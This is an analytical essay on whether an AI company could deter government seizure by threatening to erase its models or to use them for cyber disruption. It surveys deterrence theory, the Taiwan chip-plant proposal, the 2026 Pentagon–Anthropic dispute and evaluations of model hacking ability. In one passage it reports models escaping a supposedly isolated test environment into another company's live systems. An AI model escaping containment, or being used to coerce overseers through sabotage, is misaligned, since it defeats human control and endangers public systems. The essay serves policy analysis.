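# Could an AI firm deter its own government from seizing it by threatening retaliation?

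## What would it mean for an AI firm to deter its own seizure?

A frontier AI firm is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Governments increasingly regard these models as a matter of national security and may want to control them. Seizure means a state taking control of a firm's assets or decisions against its will, whether by nationalization, emergency order, court process or force. To deter seizure, a firm would have to convince the government not to act by threatening retaliation, either through cyber disruption or by destroying the assets the government wants.

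In a hypothetical case, officials in Washington have drafted an order that puts a company's data centers and models under federal management, and agents will arrive at its offices on Monday morning. On Friday the chief executive calls a senior official. She says that if the agents come, the company's best model will be gone before they reach the machine room, and some networks the government relies on will stop working. The official must decide before Monday whether she means it, whether taking over the company is worth the damage, and whether to send the agents that night instead.

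No AI firm is known to have made such a threat. The available evidence comes from deterrence theory, historical cases, measurements of AI capabilities, and the disputes of 2026.

### The basic concepts

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. The political scientist Glenn Snyder, in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), divided it into punishment and denial. Punishment threatens to hurt the opponent afterwards. For example, a firm could threaten to take down the government's payment systems if it is raided. Denial ensures that the act would not achieve its aim. For example, a firm could ensure that a raid would find no model. A good vault is also denial, but it doesn't require anyone to make a decision during the raid.

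A rough formula shows where each method works. Let G be what the government gains from a successful seizure, s the chance that the seizure succeeds, C its ordinary costs (lawsuits, compensation, departing staff), H the threatened harm and p the chance that the firm really inflicts it. If leaving the firm alone counts as zero, the government should go ahead when

sG − C − pH > 0.

If G is 100, s is 0.9 and C is 20, the government expects to gain 70 from seizure before it considers any threat. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the firm will follow through, the threatened harm has to exceed 700, seven times the value of the prize, to change the decision. A firm that used denial to push s below 0.2 would get the same result without hurting anyone outside. These numbers are made up, and the least reliable is the value of zero for leaving the firm alone. A government that is afraid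 of the firm will rate that option well below zero, and a threat of cyber disruption is likely to make it afraid.

A threat is credible when the opponent expects it to be carried out if he defies it, which means a high p in the formula. A threat to sue is credible because companies sue all the time and it costs them little. A threat to erase the company's main asset is much less credible, unless a commitment device, meaning an arrangement made in advance, prevents the company from backing out.

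The economist Thomas Schelling added the distinction between coercion and brute force in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Agents who carry the servers out of the building are using brute force. Prosecutors who tell the executives to hand over the passwords or face charges are using coercion, because they threaten harm to get what they want. Coercion depends on the victim's choice, so the victim has to believe that giving way will prevent the harm. The chief executive in the invented case therefore has to convince the official both that the networks will fail if he sends the agents and that they will keep running if he doesn't.

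Snyder and Schelling wrote mainly about states facing other states, and a firm facing its own government is in a different position. In a 1919 lecture, Max Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Private people may therefore use force only as the law allows. A bouncer, for example, may throw out a drunk but not a police officer with a warrant. Because the firm's offices, staff and bank accounts lie inside the territory, its government can arrest the person making the threat, which the United States could not do to Soviet leaders.

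The most similar idea in writing on AI is also about states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" world, in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to interfere with one another's projects. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe by default. They doubt that the arrangement would be stable even between states, because each side would have to be able to monitor and sabotage the other's projects.

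### What there is to take

The most portable part of a frontier firm is its model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. A state can therefore take the weights by copying them. If the firm still has its own copy, it loses only its exclusive control of the model.

Many AI firms rent much of their computing capacity from cloud companies, though Google owns its data centers. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, gives an example of why this matters. After Anthropic released Fable 5, a public-access version of its Mythos 5 model, the US government had access to it temporarily restricted, citing a way of getting round its safeguards. Public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud division had alerted the officials. The essay concludes that control over releases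 may end up shared among labs, cloud providers and governments. A government that only wants a model to stop running may be able to go to the cloud provider and bypass the AI firm.

A government could seize a firm's computers and weights by what Schelling calls brute force, but it would have to coerce, pay or persuade the researchers to build the next model. The Cairo Review essay argues that a Chinese lab that lost its best researchers because of nationalization could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. This seems at least as true of the United States, where researchers can resign and find other work. Mass resignation is probably the strongest lawful threat a frontier firm has.

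Whoever takes over the firm also takes on the job of serving its customers. The same essay lists the cloud contracts, energy deals, corporate users and consumer platforms that surround the leading labs. Some of the customers are government agencies, and Anthropic had already put its Claude models into classified environments before its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.

### The legal routes to control

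An act of Congress is the broadest route to seizure. In 1946 the Atomic Energy Act made the federal government the owner of virtually all fissionable material in the country, and Congress could try something similar with AI models. The Constitution would require just compensation for private property, and the amount could be enormous. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers, in connection with artificial superintelligence, to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which an article in The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning more than an immediate policy plan.

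The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the best-known existing tool. The Congressional Research Service describes its main powers in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president can require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, and can offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. The power over contracts would affect an AI firm most. The firm would have to serve the government first, but it would stay private and keep its model. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the act to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse after the Korean War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*.

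Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and lately Congress has renewed it a few months at a time. The defense authorization law passed in December 2025 moved the expiration date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law, signed on September 2 according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), then extended the act again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extends it to December 11, 2026, and The Trucker's summary of the signed law, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026), lists defense production among the authorities extended. On October 22, President Trump invoked the act to finance oil production and refining,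 according to The Straits Times's *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

What happens after December 11 is undecided. A pending House bill would renew the act until 2031 but confine the power over contracts to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. The limit looks modest, because the president declares national emergencies.

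A third route is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it to cut off an American firm's foreign customers and investors, but it is poorly suited to taking over the firm itself.

Criminal process is narrower and much quicker. A judge who finds probable cause of a crime can issue a warrant for agents to seize the servers it describes. A court can also order an executive held before trial. A firm that had just threatened the government with cyber disruption would have given prosecutors much of the evidence they needed.

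The main limit on a president acting alone is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman, facing a strike, ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily, holds that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act and weakest when the president defies Congress's will. Taking over an AI firm by executive order alone would conflict with this precedent. But the ruling came nearly eight weeks after Truman's order. The steelmakers could tolerate that delay because they got their mills back. A court can't undo what a government has learned from a set of model weights, so an AI firm that won in court might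 still have lost its trade secrets.

### How live the question is

In March 2026 two prominent executives talked publicly about nationalization, according to the technology site Futurism. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, told a conference that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and also snubbed the military, nationalization would follow. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task). But he added that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", which is weaker than Futurism's reading that he expects nationalization in the long run.

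On June 5 Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed something similar, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Internazionale's *L'impero statunitense colpisce ancora* (2026) reports that in July Altman proposed that the leading American labs give 5 percent of their shares to a public fund, and that Sanders has introduced a bill for a national fund owning 50 percent of the AI giants. When *TIME* asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might" and pointed to the government's holding in the chipmaker Intel. That deal gave the government about 9.9 percent of Intel's shares for $8.9 billion, with no seat on the board, according to CoinGape.

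Most of this is not seizure. A firm that offers 5 percent of itself is not losing control against its will, and the Intel stake gave Washington no board seat through which to control the company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies and procurement, and that by this measure it is already under way. He also suggests that firms might welcome a small public stake because it could cost them less than antitrust action or punitive regulation. Sanders's 50 percent would be different, because a fund with half the votes could run the company. The "golden shares" that some advocates want would also be different, because they would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at stake (Kim, *Why we need a TVA for AI*).

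On October 30, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), describing AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer opposes such calls in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treating them as the latest round of an old argument that arises with every major technology.

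According to the Cairo Review article, formal nationalization is not close, and government control is likely to grow gradually. The government would first learn what the labs are doing through tests and reports, then gain a say over some releases and training runs, and then move into operations through classified projects and priority access to chips and power. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if all this failed or a crisis hit. Four things could speed up the process: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, or a shock from China, such as a breakthrough. In China, the article argues, the state has so many ways to steer a company that it has less need to seize one.

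A gradual seizure is hard for a firm to deter. Schelling called this approach salami tactics, in which the opponent takes a little at a time and no single step is worth a fight. A threat to black out networks might conceivably stop a raid, but nobody would believe the firm would carry it out over a new reporting requirement. By the time the raid comes, the government may already have the access it wanted.

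### Seizing to use and seizing to stop

A government might take over an AI firm to use its technology or to stop its development. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario for each motive. In their "US National Project", the government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide, so it needs the firms' models and chips intact and their researchers able to work. They leave open how the government would bring existing projects in. In "Halt", the scenario they favor, countries jointly suspend frontier AI work, largely by controlling specialized chips, so the government would want to contain working models.

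Anthropic faced both motives within a few months in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Later, with the restriction on Fable 5, officials wanted fewer people to have the model.

Which threats can work depends on why the government wants to seize the firm. If it wants to use the model, erasing the weights would defeat the purpose of the seizure. If it wants the model gone, it might welcome the erasure, provided the firm had destroyed every copy and could not train another. Cyber disruption would hurt the government in either case, because the harm falls outside the firm.

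In practice, governments have mixed motives. In early June, around the time of the Fable 5 dispute, reports suggested that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. A government in that position wants to keep the model running for its own agencies and out of almost everyone else's hands. Losing the weights would hurt it, but less than it would hurt a government whose whole plan depended on them.

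## Would threatening to destroy the firm's assets make a state hesitate?

An AI firm that threatened to destroy its own assets would be assuming that the government couldn't replace them with something as good, or nearly as good, from another source. That assumption is safer for some assets than for others.

### What the firm could destroy or withhold

The model's weights are the obvious thing to destroy, but they may be easier to replace than they seem. A model with millions of users has to run on many machines, often in a cloud company's data centers, and a government customer may hold a copy on its own classified network. Even if the firm erased every copy, the government could try to train a replacement. A frontier training run takes weeks or months, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, projected in 2024 that a single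 run would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026, which a country could afford if it thought the technology was vital. A government that had captured the code, the data and the computers could probably make a similar model within a year if some of the staff helped.

Weights also become outdated. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab, expects a model handed to the government to fall behind the best closed models within a quarter. Within a year it might be behind what hobbyists can run at home. If that is right, erasing a model would deprive the government of a few months' advantage, and the threat is strongest just after a release.

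Research code and data are harder to replace. Probably nobody outside the firm has a full copy, and using them well depends partly on knowledge that only the staff have. Rivals have their own code but not this firm's records of what it tried and what failed. Meta's experience is a rough guide to how long rebuilding takes. It hired leading researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, by jhallard's account in early 2026, still hadn't caught up with the top American labs. The firm would probably lose the most from destroying its code and data, because it could not easily start again even if a court later reversed the seizure.

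Withholding a running service is quicker, and the firm can reverse it. jhallard notes that Anthropic has done this on a small scale, by cutting off staff at Elon Musk's company xAI who were using Claude to write software. A general shutdown would hit businesses and private users first. Most of them could move to another provider, and the firm might never get them back.

A firm could also make a model less useful to a government without destroying anything. In jhallard's thought experiment, the government obtains Anthropic's latest model and finds that it refuses work resembling domestic surveillance or automated killing, because Anthropic trained the refusals into the weights. The government eventually compels Anthropic to retrain the model, but this takes twice as long as normal, and several senior researchers leave.

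### When the threat would work

A threat to destroy the firm's assets can make a state hesitate only if the state wants the assets, it has no adequate substitute for them, and the firm can finish destroying them before anyone stops it.

The conditions multiply, so a weakness in one can't be made up by strength in the others. Let w be the share of the prize that the state can get only from this asset, k the chance that the destruction reaches every copy, and p, as before, the chance that the firm follows through. The threatened harm is now the loss of the prize itself, so the government should go ahead when

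sG(1 − pkw) − C > 0.

With the invented numbers used earlier (a prize G of 100, a 0.9 chance s of a successful seizure and costs C of 20), the firm needs pkw above about 0.78 to deter the government. If p, k and w are each 0.9, their product is only 0.73, and the government still gains about 4 from a seizure. If a rival lab can supply half of what the state wants, w is 0.5, and the government gains 25 even if the firm is certain to erase everything.

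If the firm destroyed its model, a government that already relies on it would lose that service and could end up worse off than if it had never tried to seize the firm. The formula leaves out this loss, even though it strengthens the firm's threat.

The first condition fails when a state seizes a lab to stop the technology, as in Barnett and Scher's "Halt" scenario. Erasing the weights would help such a state, since officials would no longer have to guard them against theft. When officials wanted fewer people to have Fable 5, an offer to delete it would have been a concession. A threat to publish the weights would worry such a government, because nobody could ever recall them, but it would also give the government a strong reason to seize the lab quickly.

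### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives the best available measure of how much a government depends on one lab, because the government imposed on itself the loss that a firm would threaten.

On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the military would stop using Claude. He allowed six months to avoid disrupting critical operations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*). A March 6 memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set the limit at 180 days. CBS News reported that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare. Davies could grant exemptions for mission-critical work where "no viable alternative exists" (Reuters, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month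 ramp-down, memo says*), so officials thought six months might not be enough for some uses.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline slipped from August 27 to September 2, and then to September 29 after a second memo restarted the 180-day period. It also reports that the Air Force took until May 21 to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that one of its applications relies on Claude, and nobody could have predicted how far a sudden shutdown would spread.

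On October 5, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter said it had still been using Claude the week before, including in military operations against Iran. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-run platform the Pentagon uses to organize its intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play".

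Replacing Claude was probably less difficult technically than the 220 days suggest, since some of that time was spent on paperwork. The Pentagon also kept Claude running while it brought in the alternatives, so a firm that withdrew its model overnight could do more harm than that figure suggests.

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic almost at once. OpenAI struck a deal with it within hours of the Anthropic talks collapsing, and the Pentagon has also signed contracts with Google and xAI. By September it was speeding up the move of its classified work off Claude and starting to deploy frontier models tuned for military use, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A government willing to go to this much trouble over two contract restrictions would probably not abandon a seizure it considered vital because it might lose the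 same model.

Mythos is a partial exception. In April, while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic was a risk, the administration was moving to deploy Mythos across the federal government, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. That suggests officials saw no equally good substitute at the time. A firm with such a model has more leverage, at least until a rival releases something comparable.

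Anthropic says it could not have withdrawn Claude from the Pentagon overnight. In April it told a federal appeals court that it cannot see or technically control its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that it has no "kill switch". This helped Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon had complained that the company might interfere with military operations. But the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

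The court still upheld the supply chain risk designation on September 25. It held that Anthropic's training of the model could constrain military operations even if the company had no access afterwards (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). It also noted that Anthropic could in theory send updates. But a threat to sabotage the model through an update would be weak, because a customer that expected sabotage could decline to install the update.

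If Anthropic's account is accurate, the firm cannot destroy the copies that the military relies on most. Grogan argues that governments should go further and run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because no vendor can withdraw a model that the government holds itself. A firm can still withhold the next version, and the government's copies would gradually become outdated.

### Who would bear the loss

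Destroying the firm's assets would cause its owners huge losses. Grogan reports that Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and by February 2026 valued its stake at $60.6 billion, based on its own models rather than a market price. A funding round that month valued the whole company at $380 billion. Without its weights, code or customers, the company would lose most of that value.

Most shareholders would presumably rather be compensated for a seizure than see the firm's assets destroyed. They would have a claim to just compensation if the company were seized, but there would be much less to pay for if the managers had erased everything first. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and rents computers to it, might be able to prevent the destruction.

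In its March lawsuit, Anthropic said that the government's actions had put "hundreds of millions of dollars" at near-term risk and threatened irreparable harm. A company that sues over losses of that size will have trouble convincing anyone that it would destroy hundreds of billions of dollars of its own assets.

The staff might see destroying the assets differently. According to jhallard, many core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and care more about the mission and the work than about another million, so some of them might accept the financial loss. But they might refuse to erase the work they had stayed to do. They could also go to prison, because destroying property to keep federal agents from lawfully seizing it is a crime.

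### The plan to destroy Taiwan's chip plants

The closest worked-out proposal concerns a state threatening an invader. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) if China invaded. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

McKinney and Harris thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so they looked for a way to make the conquest harmful to China. They proposed threatening to destroy TSMC's factories. Chinese factories made only 6 percent of the chips that China used in 2020, so losing TSMC would stall China's high-tech industry in the middle of a war. To make the threat believable, they suggested a mechanism that would destroy the factories automatically once an invasion was confirmed,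 along with plans to evacuate the engineers. They noted that Sweden had made a similar threat about its iron ore mines in the Second World War. They didn't think the threat would be enough by itself, so they also proposed guerrilla resistance, sanctions and the prospect of nuclear weapons for American allies.

McKinney and Harris call their plan for Taiwan deterrence by punishment. The label fits, because China wants the island and would still have it after the chip plants were destroyed. An AI firm that threatened to erase the model the government wanted to seize would be using deterrence by denial, because the government would not get the model. In one respect, this threat is easier to believe than a threat to black out public networks, since officials only have to think the firm is stubborn enough to delete its own files, not that it is willing to hurt strangers.

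The idea seemed to move closer to practice in May 2024. *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (Bloomberg Law, 2024), citing unnamed sources, reported that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, have ways to disable those machines if China invades. A longer version of the report, *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* (Bangkok Post), adds that ASML can shut the machines off remotely and that they soon stop working without its spare parts. Both companies declined to comment, but TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had said earlier that "nobody can control TSMC by force".

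McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, welcomed the remote shut-off as cleaner than demolition and less likely to happen by accident. He thought the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government also made the threat more credible. He warned that China might block the signal by cutting the fifteen fiber-optic cables that connect Taiwan to the internet. An American AI firm has no obvious equivalent of ASML, which is outside China's reach. The outside companies best placed to switch off the firm's models are American cloud providers, and the government trying to seize the firm could order them to keep the models running.

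Most critics of the plan doubted that losing the chips would be enough to deter China. In Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC*, Eric Chan of the US Air Force argued that Xi Jinping would treat it as one more loss among greater ones, and that Xi had already accepted heavy economic damage to tighten the Communist Party's control. In *Broken Nest*, a War College podcast about the article, Cliff (2022) said that China's exports to the United States and Japan are worth more than $600 billion a year, and that a war would probably end that trade whatever happened to the plants. He also thought that unification's value to China's leaders is almost entirely symbolic, so nobody can work out how large a loss would deter them. A government that seized an AI lab because it believed the nation's survival was at stake would be just as hard to deter this way, though one that wanted a useful tool would be more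 likely to weigh the losses.

In Taiwan News, Harris and McKinney replied to their Taiwanese critics that they had never claimed China wanted Taiwan for its chips. They wrote that China's dependence on the chips gave Taiwan leverage whatever China's motive. They also stressed that the destruction would come only after an invasion. But they accepted that the threat would work only if China thought Taiwan would "almost certainly" carry it out, and they left open whether Taiwan had the will.

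Other critics thought the destruction unnecessary, because the plants would fail anyway without foreign parts and support. McKinney answered that this was almost an invitation to seize them, since Chinese engineers would probably find a good enough solution in time. Similarly, in jhallard's scenario, the government ends up controlling an AI company that has lost its best people, its investors' confidence and its place at the frontier, even though nobody deletes any files. But a government that expected to manage with engineers from a rival lab would not be deterred.

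The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* raises a different objection, that Taiwan's military needs advanced chips for its missiles. By destroying its chip plants, Taiwan would disarm itself in the middle of a war. An AI firm that carried out its threat would likewise have nothing left to bargain with.

McKinney and Harris paired their threats with reassurance, which an AI firm could copy more easily than the threats. They wanted Washington to make clear that it would not support formal independence for Taiwan, so that China could hold back without feeling that it was losing the island for good. A firm could offer the government inspections, early access to new models or a say over risky releases, which would make leaving the firm alone more tolerable. The firm could make these offers without any threat, and they might do more to prevent a seizure than a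 threat would.

McKinney also worried that American export controls would erode the deterrent, because they push China to find substitutes in peacetime and so reduce the shock of losing Taiwan's chips in a war. The Pentagon's ban has similarly reduced Anthropic's leverage. Hegseth announced it a day before the war with Iran began, when the military was relying on Claude to sort its intelligence. By October the Pentagon said it was managing without Claude.

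## Could a firm threaten enough cyber disruption to matter to a state?

Cyber disruption, unlike erasing a model, would hurt even a government that had no use for the model, because it would hit services such as tax, payments or health. For the threat to work, the firm's models would have to break into well-run networks and cause damage that lasts long enough to outweigh the value of a seizure. Evidence that the models can break in grew quickly during 2026, but the evidence that governments give way to this kind of harm is older and much weaker.

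### What the models have done in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps.

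The range was an easy target. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, nobody was defending the network, it lacked common security tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

By May a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. In 3 of 10 runs it also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which centers on technology that runs industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is hard to tell by how much, because only six tasks in that test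 would take an expert eight hours or more, and the new models solved nearly all of them.

In September 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical", the highest cyber level in its risk framework. The framework's 2025 edition reserves that level for a model that could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. The rating is OpenAI's own, and it does not measure how long a victim would take to recover.

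An outside test on real products had less dramatic results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on giving the model security objectives against current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on the tasks graded easy, up from 14 percent for OpenAI's previous model, and 30 percent on the medium tasks, up from 15 percent.

The most striking result so far came on December 1 from Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI had spent five months building with an American security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the design, which included no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, took over the network's research section in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to completion, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve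 hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. AISI had expected no public model to take over that section in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Zero Energy was still very different from a live government network. It was small and had no real users or cloud services. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range's machines had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to alarms. One important Windows protection was off, software updates were out of date, and a setup error let the models directly reach internal machines that they should have had to work toward. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against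 reading the result as proof that AI can reliably breach any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did original research that AISI had not seen from earlier models.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that its results do not describe what a member of the public could do with the models, because the institute switched off their cyber safeguards. This caveat does not apply to the company that trained a model, which can switch off the safeguards itself. The company can also give the model more computing power and have its own experts steer it, both of which AISI thought would improve the results.

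### From a test network to weeks of disruption

A model that solves Zero Energy has gained control of one part of one small network. To cause disruption that a government would feel for weeks, a firm would have to get into many networks, or one that many services share, while security teams tried to throw it out. It would then have to stop the services from working, which the test didn't measure, and keep them down even after the victims had switched to backups, spare systems and paper.

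A recent attack in Britain shows how much difference the fallbacks make. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion on the night of November 26, 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the government has not identified the tools or the attackers, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The department took a range of services offline as a precaution, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026), so part of the disruption was its own choice. The online service for the main working-age benefit came back after six days, while those for pensions and disability payments were still down, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack*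 (2026).

A missed pension payday would have been a political crisis, but payments never stopped, and claimants who couldn't log in could still phone or visit an office.

Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but the utilities sent crews to work the switches by hand and restored supply within hours. An attack can do much more damage if it spreads through software that many organizations share. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released through a Ukrainian accounting program in 2017, caused losses that the White House put at more than $10 billion, and some of the companies it hit needed weeks to recover. But it spread around the world and hit Russian companies too. An AI firm that caused harm on that scale would probably hurt its own customers and investors as well as the government.

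So disruption lasting weeks is possible, and human hackers achieved it before models could do any of this.

### What a coercive cyber threat requires

In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan set out what a coercive threat needs to succeed. The threat has to be clear, so that the target knows what will happen and what it must do to avoid it. Defiance has to be worse for the target than compliance. The target also has to believe that the threatener is able and willing to act, and that compliance will spare it the harm. Borghard and Lonergan concluded that cyber operations alone are a weak tool of coercion and work better alongside other forms of power.

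States often fail to make cyber threats clear. They usually prefer to hide their role in an intrusion, and the target may mistake an intrusion meant as a warning for espionage or a technical fault. A firm could avoid this by telephoning the officials concerned, but it would then give up the anonymity that lets states get away with cyberattacks.

The requirement to spare a government that complies is harder for a firm to meet. An official who calls off a raid would want to know that the firm's agents have left the government's networks, but the firm can't easily prove this because the official can't see what remains there. The firm might also be unable to control its own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from what the company believed was an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*,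 blame the people who set up the test, not machines "going rogue". That is a sensible reading, but it would not reassure an official who had to rely on the same people to call off an attack.

A firm may struggle to convince the government that it can carry out its threat. A country can parade a missile without making it less dangerous, but a cyberattack usually depends on a weakness that the target doesn't know about. If the firm proves that it can break in, it also shows the target what to repair, but if it keeps the details secret, the target may decide that it is bluffing. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), by the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, describes this problem in the hacking of nuclear command systems, but the reasoning applies widely.

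Suppose a firm tells the Treasury that it can stop federal payments, and the Treasury asks for proof. If the firm briefly interrupts one payment system, engineers will look for the cause, fix the vulnerability and check similar systems for it. They may miss some vulnerabilities, but the firm's next threat will depend on those, and the firm won't know which they are until it tries to use them.

Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that damage done over the internet is usually temporary, so it matters most when the attacker uses the interruption to do something lasting, such as moving troops. A firm has no troops. Once the government had restored its networks, it would still have its police and courts, and its officials would be angrier at the firm than before.

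### How often cyber operations win concessions

The broadest count of how often cyber operations coerce states is in *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness. It covers 192 publicly known operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. In 11 of them, about 6 percent, the target changed its behavior in the way the attacker wanted. The attacker in those cases had usually also used military threats, sanctions or diplomacy, which may account for some of the concessions.

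The 6 percent figure is better evidence of what happens after a threat fails than of whether a threat would fail. The main reason is that the dataset counts only operations that were carried out, so it would omit any case in which a firm's warning persuaded a government to leave it alone. Many of the operations were also espionage, which isn't meant to win a concession, and governments may give way in secret. Schelling thought compellence, meaning threats intended to make an opponent do something, was usually harder than deterrence. A government that is deterred only has to do nothing, and it can claim that it never planned to act.

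The attackers in past attempts at cyber coercion were states, some with thousands of trained hackers and armed forces behind them, and they still rarely got their way. This suggests that lack of capability was not why they usually failed.

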